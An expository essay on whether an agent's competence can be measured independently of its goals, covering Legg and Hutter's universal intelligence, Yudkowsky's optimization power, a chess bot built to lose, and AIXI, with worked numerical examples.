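# Goal-relative definitions of intelligence and measuring competence independent of ends

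## What it means to call an agent more capable

When researchers call one AI system more capable than another, they usually mean that it gets better results, such as solving more problems, winning more games or collecting more of some reward. Most formal definitions of intelligence also judge a system by its results. Somebody has to decide which results count as better, so each of these definitions contains a goal or a weighted set of goals. This causes no trouble while everyone agrees about the goals, but it matters when people or machines with different goals use the word "capable", or when someone claims that a system is highly capable regardless of its goal. That last claim has a clear meaning only if competence can be measured without first choosing a goal.

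### The basic vocabulary

The standard setting comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates it with a game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether there will be zero, one or two heads. A right guess wins both coins and a wrong guess wins nothing. The player is the *agent*, a system that receives observations and chooses actions. The coins and the person tossing them are the *environment*, which is whatever the agent acts on. In these models the environment also issues the *reward*, here a dollar or nothing. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. "Always guess one" is the best policy for fair coins, since it wins half the time and either other guess wins a quarter of the time. With bent coins that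 land heads nine times in ten, guessing two wins 81 percent of rounds and guessing one wins only 18 percent. A policy of counting heads and switching guesses when the coins look bent will eventually do well in both versions.

This section uses "agent" in a broad sense. Legg and Hutter count any rule that produces actions as an agent, even a program that prints the digits of √e and ignores everything it observes. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) uses a stricter definition that excludes any entity that pursues no goal. The broad sense is more useful here because it separates what a system does from the goal used to score it.

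A *preference ordering* ranks outcomes from worst to best but doesn't measure how much better one is than another. That is enough for choosing between certain outcomes but not between gambles. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses this choice as a test item: 10 dollars for certain, 30 dollars with a 50 percent chance, or 500 dollars with a 1 percent chance. Everyone who prefers more money to less ranks the amounts the same way, but that ranking doesn't determine which option to take. A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, so an agent can compare gambles by their average utility. Two utility functions that fit the same ordering can favor different options. If utility equals the number of dollars, the averages are 10, 15 and 5, and the middle option is best. If utility is the square root of the dollars, the averages are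 about 3.2, 2.7 and 0.2, and the certain 10 dollars is best.

A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. Most of the literature takes final goals as given and treats intelligence as skill at finding ways to achieve them. The orthogonality thesis, the claim that nearly any level of intelligence could go with nearly any final goal, relies on the same view. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) objects that working out which goals are worth pursuing could itself be a form of intelligence, and that the narrower definition favours machines that cannot question the goals their designers assign them.

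A *success criterion* is the rule by which a test scores an outcome as better or worse. It need not match the tested agent's goal, and agreeing on the reward does not fully determine it. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round with one that explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the totals are 90 and 36. The explorer catches up at round 640 and leads after that. Which agent is better depends on how much a reward now is worth relative to a reward later, which cannot be determined from either agent's behaviour.

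The last distinction is between *competence* (or capability), which is what an agent can bring about, and *propensity*, which is what it tends to do when nothing forces or instructs it otherwise. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes this distinction in similar words. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give it a mathematical form. In a standard model from psychological testing, a subject with ability $\theta$ passes an item of difficulty $b$ with probability $\sigma(a(\theta-b))$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1 and $a$ sets its steepness. In this model, more ability never lowers the chance of passing. For a propensity, they multiply a rising curve by a falling one, so success is likely only within a band and becomes less likely when the tendency is either too weak or too strong.

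One of their examples is a system that likes red and has to pick the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds 100 dollars and the blue pot 101, even a slight liking for red produces the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds 200, only a strong liking does. The system may be able to count accurately in both cases. Picking red is a mistake only because the test scores money, and the same choices would be correct for someone who collects red pots. So calling a tendency harmful, or a band ideal, presupposes a success criterion.

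### What 71 definitions have in common

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) contains 71 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and expert groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. On a generous reading, 42 of them mention success, goals, solving problems or adapting. These include 10 of the 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and expert groups, 17 of the 35 from psychologists and 15 of the 18 from AI researchers. AI researchers supply a good part of this majority, while the psychologists fall just short of half. Without the definitions that mention solving problems but not success, goals or adapting, the total drops to about half.

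Some definitions mention goals explicitly. The psychologist J. P. Das wrote of planning one's behavior "with an end in view", and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel of achieving complex goals in complex environments. Others refer to adaptation, which sounds more neutral but still needs a standard for judging how well an organism has adapted. Survival and reproduction are possible biological standards. Legg and Hutter point out that if the number of offspring measured success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth.

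Most later work quotes Legg and Hutter's definition, that intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...". They deliberately leave the goals unspecified because individuals want different things.

Legg and Hutter grant that an agent with nothing to apply its intelligence to might still be intelligent in some abstract sense. They include a goal in their definition because they think such intelligence would be "unobservable and, more importantly, of no practical consequence". This argument is about evidence, since observers need some goal to detect intelligence. It doesn't settle whether an agent's intelligence is the same whatever its goal, or whether calling an agent intelligent means little until a goal is specified. Most of the disagreement about measuring competence apart from ends is about which of these views is closer to the truth.

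The agent also needs a practical way to find out what the goal is. Building one in would limit each agent to a single goal, and explaining it in words assumes that the agent understands language. Legg and Hutter therefore give the environment a channel that carries only reward. In a narrow sense the agent's goal is always to collect reward, but the environment determines what earns it, so in a broader sense the goal can be anything, much as a trainer can use treats to teach a dog many tricks. Their formal measure of universal intelligence, a weighted sum of expected reward over all computable environments, depends on this channel. One drawback, which they acknowledge in discussing tests on animals, is that a subject may fail either because it couldn't do the task or because it never worked out what the task was.

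### Faculties or results

Many of the remaining definitions in the collection describe what goes on inside the agent. N. E. Haggerty listed sensation, perception, memory, imagination and reasoning, among others. L. M. Terman named the ability to think abstractly, and L. L. Thurstone named a capacity for abstraction that depends on inhibiting impulses. These definitions seem to avoid goals altogether.

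Legg and Hutter object to defining intelligence by particular capacities. They argue that Terman's definition replaces the problem of defining intelligence with that of defining abstract thinking, and that a fixed list of faculties is too narrow for machines, which might get good results using capacities that humans lack. Legg and Hutter prefer to treat intelligence as the *effect* of whatever capacities an agent has. A list also needs weights, but as *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) observes, authors disagree about which capacities are essential and how much each should count, and it is hard to see how to settle the weights without asking what the capacities are for.

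If intelligence is defined as getting good results, it cannot explain why an agent gets them. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) accept this consequence in *On the Measure of a Model*. They distinguish the view that a system is intelligent because it achieves many goals from the view that a hidden trait enables it to do so, and they recommend dropping the trait. Part of their evidence is that language models rank differently on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles meant to test intelligence, and on LMArena, which ranks models by human preference. This is a good reason to distrust the puzzles as a guide to what users like, but it is weaker evidence against a hidden trait, because one puzzle set could measure that trait badly.

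They replace it with "generality", written $E_{t\sim Q}[f_M(t)]$, which is the performance $f_M(t)$ of model $M$ on task $t$, averaged over a distribution $Q$ of tasks. The formula includes no hidden trait, but it depends on ends in two ways. Each $f_M(t)$ needs a success criterion for its task, and $Q$ sets the weight of each task.

More recent attempts to define intelligence by an inner process run into a similar problem. François Chollet's definition, which *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) sets beside the goal-based one, is the efficiency with which a learner turns experience and prior knowledge into new skills. This definition doesn't specify a goal, but any skill is a skill at some task. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, reviews six families of definition and favours the ability to predict. Prediction alone is insufficient because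 it leaves out what predictions do for the agent, so Chen adds the ability to benefit from them, which again requires a standard for what counts as a benefit.

### A chess engine built to lose

A chess program shows that this is more than a quarrel about words. Lichess, a chess website, hosts a bot called WorstFish, whose profile invites visitors to try to lose to it. The bot uses Stockfish 14, a version of one of the strongest chess engines, to evaluate each legal move for up to a tenth of a second, and then plays the worst one.

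WorstFish picks the move it evaluates lowest, which makes it good at losing. By the usual success criterion, it is a terrible player, and it would probably finish below a program that picks its moves at random. But changing one comparison in its code, so that it picks the highest evaluation instead, would make it a formidable opponent. No such change would help the random program. The two programs have similar records, so using those records to measure capability would badly underestimate WorstFish.

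Losing at chess can also take skill, a point that came up in a forum thread Birchfield (2021) started about a similar engine, *A Stockfish that tries to lose every game of chess*. Losing is easy against an opponent who is trying to win, but a player facing one who isn't has to force the opponent to deliver checkmate. One poster, H. G. Muller, called it a common misconception that playing for the opposite goal only requires turning the evaluation upside down. A good loser begins much as a good winner does, by capturing nearly everything, and only then uses its superior force to make the opponent win. Another poster, Uri Blass, showed a game in which White did this to an opponent that moved at random, acquiring a second queen and getting checkmated by a pawn on move 65. A third doubted that the method would work on an engine that was itself trying to lose, and a game against a random mover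 doesn't settle that. Still, winning and losing on purpose require a good deal of the same skill.

The criterion matters even when nobody is playing to lose. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) scored engines by how often they chose the move a human player had made. Maia, a network trained on human games, matched between 46 and 52 percent of moves, depending on the players' strength. Stockfish and Leela, both far stronger at winning, never matched more than 46 percent. Searching through possible continuations, which is central to winning, made Maia's predictions worse.

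### Four meanings of "independent of ends"

People who want a measure of competence that does not depend on ends may mean any of four things. Comparing Stockfish, WorstFish and the random mover is enough to distinguish the four.

A measure is *goal-free* if its definition mentions no goal. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) aims for such a measure, based on a property of analogy rather than on particular tasks and goals. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, go further and locate general intelligence in the process by which an agent comes to have problems and goals. In chess, a goal-free measure might be how accurately a program evaluates positions. Stockfish and WorstFish would then score about the same, and the random mover would score far lower.

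A measure might instead be *unanimous*, meaning that it ranks agents the same way for every goal. The three programs have no unanimous ranking, because scoring by wins puts Stockfish first, the random mover second and WorstFish last, while scoring by losses reverses that order. Weinbaum and Veitas think this is generally the case. They argue that a "universal goal" is absurd, because whatever an agent does for one part of it will harm another part.

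That objection is strongest against agents whose policy stays the same whatever goal they are given. A *goal-conditioned* agent takes the goal as an input. A version of Stockfish that accepted "win" or "lose" as an instruction could beat the random mover at both. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines such an agent as competent if, on every goal up to some level of complexity, its chance of success is close enough to that of the best possible policy. This sets a minimum standard for every goal, but two agents that meet it may still each be better at different goals.

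Scores might also be averaged over many goals, as in the formula for generality. Suppose a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0, and a program's average score is $s$. If the goal is to lose instead, its score is $1-s$. If winning has weight $w$ and losing has weight $1-w$, the combined score is $ws+(1-w)(1-s)$. With equal weights, every program scores one half. Stockfish ranks first if $w$ is slightly above one half, and WorstFish ranks first if $w$ is slightly below.

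Finally, we might judge each agent by its *own goal*. Robert Sternberg's definition in the collection does this, defining intelligence as skill in achieving whatever you want in life, whether good grades or a career in basketball. By that standard, Stockfish and WorstFish both do very well against ordinary opponents. The random mover is hard to score because it has no obvious goal. An agent can also do well by having an easy goal. For example, a program that aims to lose can succeed in every game by resigning on the first move, as one poster in Birchfield's thread pointed out.

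## Intelligence as the power to hit a small target

Judging agents by their own goals requires accounting for how easy each goal is, since an agent that aims to lose at chess can resign without any skill. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed measuring how rare it is for a possible outcome to be at least as good as the one achieved. His post *Optimization*, from earlier that year, illustrates the idea with a Toyota Corolla. The car contains roughly $10^{29}$ atoms, and almost every other arrangement of them would be useless for driving. Better cars are possible, so the Corolla isn't optimal, but its designers still had to hit a tiny target among those arrangements.

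### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

To calculate the score, rank all the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences. Count the outcomes at least as good as the one the agent achieved, including that one, and divide by the total number. Then take the negative base-2 logarithm, which turns a small fraction into a number of bits:

$$OP(x) = -\log_2 \frac{|\{x' : x' \succeq x\}|}{|\Omega|}$$

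Here $\Omega$ is the set of outcomes, $x$ is the one achieved, and $x' \succeq x$ means that $x'$ is at least as good as $x$. An agent that achieves the second best of eight outcomes has hit a target containing two of the eight, which scores 2 bits. The best outcome scores 3 bits and the worst scores 0. Each extra bit halves the target, so a score of 20 bits means hitting a target that contains about one in a million of the possible outcomes.

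Yudkowsky wanted a measure that could compare agents with different goals. His post *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) explains why average utility can't do this. Adding 3 to all of an agent's utilities, or multiplying them all by 5, leaves its preferences unchanged, so comparing one agent's average of 40 with another's 12 is meaningless. Rarity gives agents a common unit, so a stamp collector and a chess player can both score 20 bits.

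The score still depends on the goal. If we reverse the ranking of the eight outcomes, the second best becomes the second worst. Seven of the eight are then at least as good, so the same outcome scores only 0.19 bits. Picking at random from the eight would score about 1.1 bits on average. Scores can't go below zero, so a very low score might reflect bad luck or skillful pursuit of the opposite goal. WorstFish, the bot built to lose at chess, would score close to zero if the goal were to win.

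An observer can sometimes apply the idea without knowing an agent's final goal. Yudkowsky imagines finding alien machinery with superconducting cables that work at high temperatures. The cables are a remarkably good way to move electricity, whatever the aliens use it for. But the observer still has to rank ways of moving electricity.

### What would have happened anyway

Besides a preference ordering, the measure needs a way of counting outcomes. Suppose we describe the best of the eight outcomes in more detail and find that it comes in nine equally good versions. There are now 16 outcomes, and ten of them are at least as good as the former second best, so its score drops from 2 bits to about 0.7. If we split the worst outcome into nine versions instead, the same outcome scores 3 bits, although the agent and its preferences haven't changed in either case.

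*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) avoids this by replacing the count with a default distribution $p$, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent doesn't act. The score becomes

$$OP(x) = -\log_2 \sum_{x' \succeq x} p(x')$$

so 2 bits now means that the default chance of doing at least this well was one in four. Splitting an outcome no longer matters, because its versions share its probability. This default is the third input, the baseline, and it can change the score a great deal. If a chess program loses on purpose to Stockfish, it earns almost nothing, since random moves would lose too. If its opponent is also trying to lose, and random moves would get checkmated in only one game in a thousand, the same result is worth about 10 bits.

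This is an improvement, but the default now has to capture how hard the task is. One commenter on the post points out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. A good default would reflect this difference, but explaining it is close to the original problem. The same commenter imagines two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but simple counting gives the first a vastly higher score.

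The default also has to leave out the agent's own skill. Suppose a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict the turns, but you can predict that you'll arrive, because you expect a competent friend to get you there whichever way the car turns first. A baseline might instead have the friend turn at random at every intersection. To get that baseline, you have to set aside the friend's competence while keeping your other beliefs. *Meaning and Agency*, an essay quoted in a comment on *Optimisation Measures* (2023), argues that a general procedure for doing this would probably already need some way to detect agents. That seems right, and it makes the measure more useful for scoring a known agent than for finding one.

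People often judge intelligence against a much higher baseline than chance. Yudkowsky observes that a solution that seems obvious to us doesn't seem improbable, even if a chimpanzee could never find it. In 2008, he said this partly explained the common complaint that AI had made no progress, since programs far better than random search could still fall short of what any person finds obvious.

### Ranks and amounts

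Relying on a ranking alone causes trouble when an action's outcome is uncertain. *Optimisation Measures* gives an example with three outcomes, worth 0, 3 and 4 units of utility and equally likely by default. One action guarantees the middle outcome, and another gives an even chance of the best or the worst. The table adds the option of doing nothing. Each option's score is its average number of bits.

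| Option | Average utility | Average rank score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee the middle outcome | 3.00 | 0.58 |
| Do nothing | 2.33 | 0.72 |
| Even chance of best or worst | 2.00 | 0.79 |

The two columns put the options in opposite orders. By rank, the gamble is the strongest optimization, although it leaves the agent worse off on average than doing nothing.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to repair this by basing the score on the share of default expected utility, measured from the worst outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. In the example, the best outcome supplies 4 of the 7 units, so achieving it scores 0.81 bits. But adding an impossible outcome with a utility of −1,000 raises the score for the same achievement to 1.58 bits, because all three real outcomes are now about equally far above the worst. The post claims that adding such an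 outcome can push the score as low as one likes, but by its own formula the score rises toward the ordinary rank score. The objection still holds, because an impossible outcome shouldn't affect the score at all.

*Optimisation Measures* then lists six conditions that a utility-based measure should meet. It should vary continuously, and stay the same when utility is rescaled or a constant is added to it. It should be zero when average utility doesn't change, and higher when average utility is higher. The score for a gamble should be the average of the scores for its outcomes. A short proof shows that any measure meeting all six is expected utility with a new zero point and unit, so it adds little to expected utility.

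Scott Garrabrant's proposal, in the same post, drops the last condition. It gives an action credit for the smallest change to the default probabilities that would do at least as well on average. In the example, the default gives each outcome a probability of one third. Changing the probabilities to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, from worst to best, is enough to match the guaranteed 3 units. That change measures 0.14 bits by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The gamble gets a slightly negative score, as it should. However, the measure now needs utilities as well as a ranking, so its users must agree on how much better each outcome is.

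### Scoring policies instead of outcomes

A lottery winner achieves a rare and excellent outcome without any skill. To reduce the role of luck, we can score the agent's policy instead. Yudkowsky suggested asking how few plans have an expected utility at least as high as the chosen one. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel give a formal version in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021), as part of a larger theory of agents that reason about their own place in the physical world. In simplified notation, with logarithms in base 2, the intelligence of an agent $G$ is

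$$g(G) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi \sim \xi}\left[L(\pi) \le L(\pi_G)\right]$$

where $\pi_G$ is the agent's policy, $\xi$ is a baseline distribution over policies, and $L(\pi)$ is the loss from following policy $\pi$, given a prior over hypotheses about the world. Lower losses are better, so the formula gives the chance that a policy drawn from the baseline would do at least as well as the agent's.

In the game of guessing how many of two fair coins will land heads, suppose the baseline contains only the policies "always guess zero", "always guess one" and "always guess two", with equal weight. The scores depend on how well each policy does on average, not on the result of a single round. Always guessing one is the best of the three, so it scores $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. Always guessing two scores 0 bits, because all three policies do at least as well.

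Kosoy and Appel suggest a simplicity prior as the baseline, which gives more weight to policies that short programs can produce. This helps with an objection that the philosopher Toby Ord raised in the comments on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*. Suppose two tasks each require outputting ten million bits. In the first, no two neighboring bits may differ, and in the second, the bits must make a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Only two strings solve the first task, all zeros and all ones, so counting solutions gives it a score of 9,999,999 bits. The second has vastly more solutions and scores lower, although it seems much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first really would be harder for someone who could only try random strings and learn whether they passed. It seems easy because we immediately think of a short program that solves it. A simplicity baseline would give that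 program a good deal of weight, so printing ten million zeros would no longer earn millions of bits.

Even so, the formula needs a source for the loss function. It also doesn't account for how much computation an agent uses. Kosoy and Appel expect that agents with arbitrarily high finite scores exist, because an agent could search through policies by brute force until it found one close to the best.

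### Skill and resources

To exclude this kind of brute force, Yudkowsky suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used. Evolution has produced butterflies, which human engineers can't build, but it took billions of years and an enormous number of trials. Yudkowsky still calls evolution stupid by human standards, because engineers achieve so much with far less. On this view, intelligence is *efficient* optimization, and memory and processing power count among the resources used.

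The economist Robin Hanson asked what distinguished optimization power from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely goals. He thought that simply dividing optimization power by resources made little sense, and Yudkowsky largely conceded the point in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*. Suppose one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion calculations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion calculations, but the second mind has hit a target about a trillion times smaller with only twice the computation. Random search would need about a trillion times as many attempts. Yudkowsky accepted that the result might be only a partial ordering, in which one agent ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. Many pairs would then be unranked, such as when one agent achieves more but also uses more.

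Combining different resources into one total also requires deciding how much each is worth relative to the others. If a mind would give up two units of processing for one unit of memory, an observer can't tell whether memory is worth that much or the mind uses its processing badly. Market prices don't settle this, because they reflect what buyers want. Fuel is worth far more to someone crossing a desert than to someone playing chess. Dividing by resources therefore makes the measure depend on goals a second time.

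In *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) measure the intelligence of living things, including amoebas that follow chemical signals, by comparing an organism's search with a random walk. They divide the energy the random walk uses by the energy the organism uses and take the base-10 logarithm, instead of dividing bits by resources. If the random walk uses a million units of energy and the organism uses a thousand, the score is 3. This handles energy well, but someone still has to specify what the organism is searching for.

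Not all resources get used up like energy. *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources* points out that a billion dollars would help a person achieve goals in many environments without making that person any smarter. The same goes for physical strength, charisma and powerful friends. A commenter replied that money belongs to the environment, and that Legg and Hutter's formal measure tests only what a learning algorithm brings to each environment. That works for money, but a person's strength and charisma are harder to treat as part of the environment because, in humans, they depend on the body, as intelligence does. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* similarly attributes political leaders' power mostly to the authority and trust that other people give them.

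It is better to compare the agent with other policies that have the same resources than to divide. Kosoy and Appel's formula can do this, because the baseline policies can start with the same body and bank account as the agent. Inherited money then doesn't raise the agent's score by itself, although it may allow elaborate plans that only a skilled agent would find.

### A falling rock with a perfect score

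Suppose a rock falls onto a grid of 1,024 squares, and a preference ordering ranks the square where it landed first and all the others equally last. Only one outcome in 1,024 is that good, so the rock scores 10 bits, the highest score possible. It would have scored the same wherever it landed, if the ordering were chosen to match. In a comment on *Optimization*, Hanson made the general point that without some limit on the possible preferences, any behavior optimizes something.

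The objection matters when an observer has to infer an agent's goal from its behavior, but not when someone fixes the ordering in advance, as in an ordinary test. Yudkowsky replies that an observer should attribute a goal only if doing so shortens the description of what happens. Naming the rock's square takes 10 bits, and so does naming the square it supposedly wanted, so attributing a goal saves nothing. If a homing pigeon returns to the same square 20 times, listing its landings separately takes 200 bits, but naming its home takes only 10 bits, and all 20 landings follow from it.

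Compression alone isn't enough, since a coin that always lands heads is just as easy to describe. Yudkowsky therefore adds that there should be no equally good description that leaves out goals, as "it always lands heads" does for the coin. Talk of goals is most useful when we can't predict a system's steps, especially after disturbing it, but can still predict where it will end up. Whether a description needs goals therefore depends on the observer. A mind powerful enough to model a human brain as a machine wouldn't need to mention the person's goals.

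One can also restrict the goals directly. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define a measure that works with either a known utility function or a specified class of utility functions. A class that leaves out "landing on exactly this square" would exclude the rock's perfect score, but someone has to choose the class.

Penalizing complicated orderings has a drawback too. Suppose two people can control how a coin lands. One wants 30 heads in a row, and the other wants a particular random-looking string of 30 heads and tails. If both succeed, each has hit a target with a one in $2^{30}$ chance, which is worth 30 bits. But the second person's goal takes about 30 bits to describe, so subtracting that length leaves almost nothing, while the first person keeps nearly the full score. The length of a description also depends on the language used, and a language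 with a short word for the second string would make that goal simple.

The penalty is reasonable as a rule about evidence. After seeing a random-looking string once, we have little reason to think anyone wanted it. If the second person produces it ten times, the total is 300 bits and the description still takes only 30, which is strong evidence of skill. But as a definition of competence, the penalty is biased toward simple goals, because the two people had the same control over the coin from the first flip.

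## Universal intelligence: reward across all computable environments

Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence also favors simplicity, but it gives more weight to simpler test environments instead of simpler goals. Every agent faces the same infinite collection of environments, each with its own rule for giving out reward.

### From single rewards to a total

In each cycle of a test, the environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. This produces a history $o_1r_1a_1o_2r_2a_2\ldots$. The agent $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after any history. The environment $\mu$ is a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward. The agent's internal workings don't affect its score, so a lookup table would score as well as a clever algorithm that took the same actions.

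One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a playground slide. In cycle $k$, an agent at the bottom can rest for a reward of $2^{-k-4}$ or climb for no reward. If it climbs, it slides down in the next cycle and earns $2^{-(k+1)}$. Always resting earns 1/16 in total, while alternating between climbing and sliding earns $1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + \cdots = 1/3$. An agent that considers only the next reward therefore earns less than a fifth of what it could by looking two cycles ahead.

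The rewards in this game shrink quickly because the total reward in an endless game could otherwise be infinite, and many different agents would tie. The usual way to prevent this is to discount future rewards by multiplying a reward $i$ cycles away by $\gamma^i$ for some $\gamma$ below 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.95, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 when it is 10 cycles away and about 0.004 when it is 100 cycles away. With this discount, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead.

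Legg and Hutter reject a fixed discount rate because some task will always need a longer horizon. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. They also want a single definition of intelligence, and each value of $\gamma$ would give a different one. Their solution is to admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The value of an agent in an environment is then its expected total reward, with no discount:

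$$V^{\pi}_{\mu} = \mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1$$

This removes the parameter but not the preference between early and late rewards. Each environment has its own reward schedule, and its weight determines how much that schedule counts. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, object that the cap encourages haste. Delaying a large part of the reward usually takes a longer program, so simple environments will tend to give most of it early. The slide fits this pattern, since three quarters of the better agent's total comes from its first descent.

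### Weighting environments by simplicity

Legg and Hutter include every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, provided it keeps total reward within the cap. These environments can be random. For example, a very short program can calculate that heads and tails are equally likely, even though no program can predict a typical series of coin tosses. Legg and Hutter exclude noncomputable environments because many have no finite description and most have too little structure for an agent to learn anything. They add that no known law of physics falls outside the computable class.

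Infinitely many environments can't all have the same weight, so some must count more than others. Legg and Hutter base the weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Human intelligence tests also rely on this principle. The expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

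To measure simplicity, they use Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something on a chosen universal computer. This computer is called the reference machine, and changing it can change how agents rank. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A typical random string of the same length has no description much shorter than itself. The complexity of an environment, $K(\mu)$, is in effect the length of the shortest program that runs it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, which gives the full measure:

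$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $E$ is the set of all computable environments that respect the cap, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the universal intelligence of agent $\pi$.

A complex environment can be easy, since it might give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter still weight environments by complexity, because Occam's razor applies to hypotheses about how the world works, and an agent has to form such hypotheses before it knows which details matter.

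The weights also reduce the role of luck. Suppose someone lays twenty 10-dollar notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn. The player gets the note only by saying yes. After trying both answers a few times, a sensible player will keep saying yes. Unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes in round 13. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no in that round and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence means taking the actions most likely to succeed given what the agent knows, even if they sometimes turn out badly.

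The universal intelligence formula fits this conclusion because a game in which answering yes always earns a reward needs a shorter program than the same game with a fatal exception. If describing the exception takes 10 more bits, the fatal version has 1/1,024 of the ordinary version's weight. By answering yes, the sensible player lowers its score a little in the fatal version and raises it much more in the ordinary one.

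### Two agents in three environments

An example shows how strongly the weights favor simple environments. Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Agent A is good in the simplest environment and useless in the most complex, while Agent B is mediocre in the simplest and perfect in the most complex.

| Complexity | Weight | A's expected reward | B's expected reward | Added to A's score | Added to B's score |
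|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.125 |
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.050 | 0.088 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.000 | 0.031 |
| Total | | | | 0.275 | 0.244 |

Agent A scores higher, although B does better in two of the three environments and has a higher unweighted average (0.73 against 0.43). A's lead of 0.4 in the simplest environment adds 0.1 points to its weighted score, while B's perfect result in the most complex one adds only about 0.03.

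Legg and Hutter regard this as a strength. They compare Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, with a simple program that keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations. The simple program would lose to Deep Blue at chess, but it can exploit basic patterns in a huge number of environments, while Deep Blue can only play chess. Deep Blue therefore gets the lower score. That seems right for a measure of *general* intelligence. It is less clear that an agent should get so little credit for mastering complicated environments when it does poorly in very simple ones. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that a genius who isn't very good at simple things would score badly.

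### Where the goal enters

The formula has no separate symbol for the goal, which is part of the environment $\mu$. So the goal in Legg and Hutter's narrow sense is always to collect reward, but what earns reward can vary from one environment to the next.

Chess with a reward for winning and chess with a reward for losing are two separate environments. Their programs can differ by only a few bits, so they have similar weights. Stockfish would do well only in the first, and WorstFish only in the second. A player with the same knowledge of chess that also kept track of its rewards could learn after a few games which result was rewarded, and then do well in both. Universal intelligence averages over many goals, so agents that can discover a goal as well as pursue it tend to score higher.

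Something still has to determine when the agent is rewarded. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, acknowledge that rewards for particular agents are not built into the universe. Reward is an interpretation of what happens, much as pain is the body's interpretation of touching something hot. If the agent made this interpretation itself, it could give itself the maximum reward. They think the most accurate model would have three parts: an agent, an environment, and a separate goal system that observes the environment and rewards the agent. For convenience, they treat the goal system as part of the environment. Separating the two makes the dependence on goals easy to see, because replacing the goal system changes the agent's score even if the agent and the rest of the world stay the same.

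A highly able agent that didn't care about reward would score badly on this measure. It could get the same score as an agent that tried to earn reward and failed, although only the second lacks skill.

### AIXI, the highest-scoring agent

AIXI, an agent Hutter had described in earlier work, has the highest possible universal intelligence. It considers every computable environment that fits its history so far, giving more weight to simpler ones. It then works out every way the interaction could continue and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

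Suppose AIXI had only two environments to consider. One has a complexity of 2 bits and gives a reward for pressing the left button, and the other has a complexity of 3 bits and gives an equal reward for pressing the right button. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/8, so the first environment is twice as likely, and AIXI presses left. If no reward follows, it rules out the first environment and presses right from then on. The real AIXI weighs and rules out environments in the same way, but considers infinitely many of them.

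AIXI's top score isn't independent evidence that the measure is good, because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had designed to reflect AIXI's equations. A more informative result is Hutter's proof that AIXI eventually performs optimally in every environment where a general agent can do so. The proof doesn't cover environments where one wrong move does permanent damage and the agent can't tell beforehand which move to avoid.

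No computer can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly. To find the complexity of an environment, we would need to know whether any shorter program also produces it. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can distinguish all of them from programs that are merely slow. The sum also includes infinitely many environments, which may never end. AIXI is uncomputable too, because it needs the same complexities. Even if it could look them up, averaging over all possible futures would be too slow to be practical.

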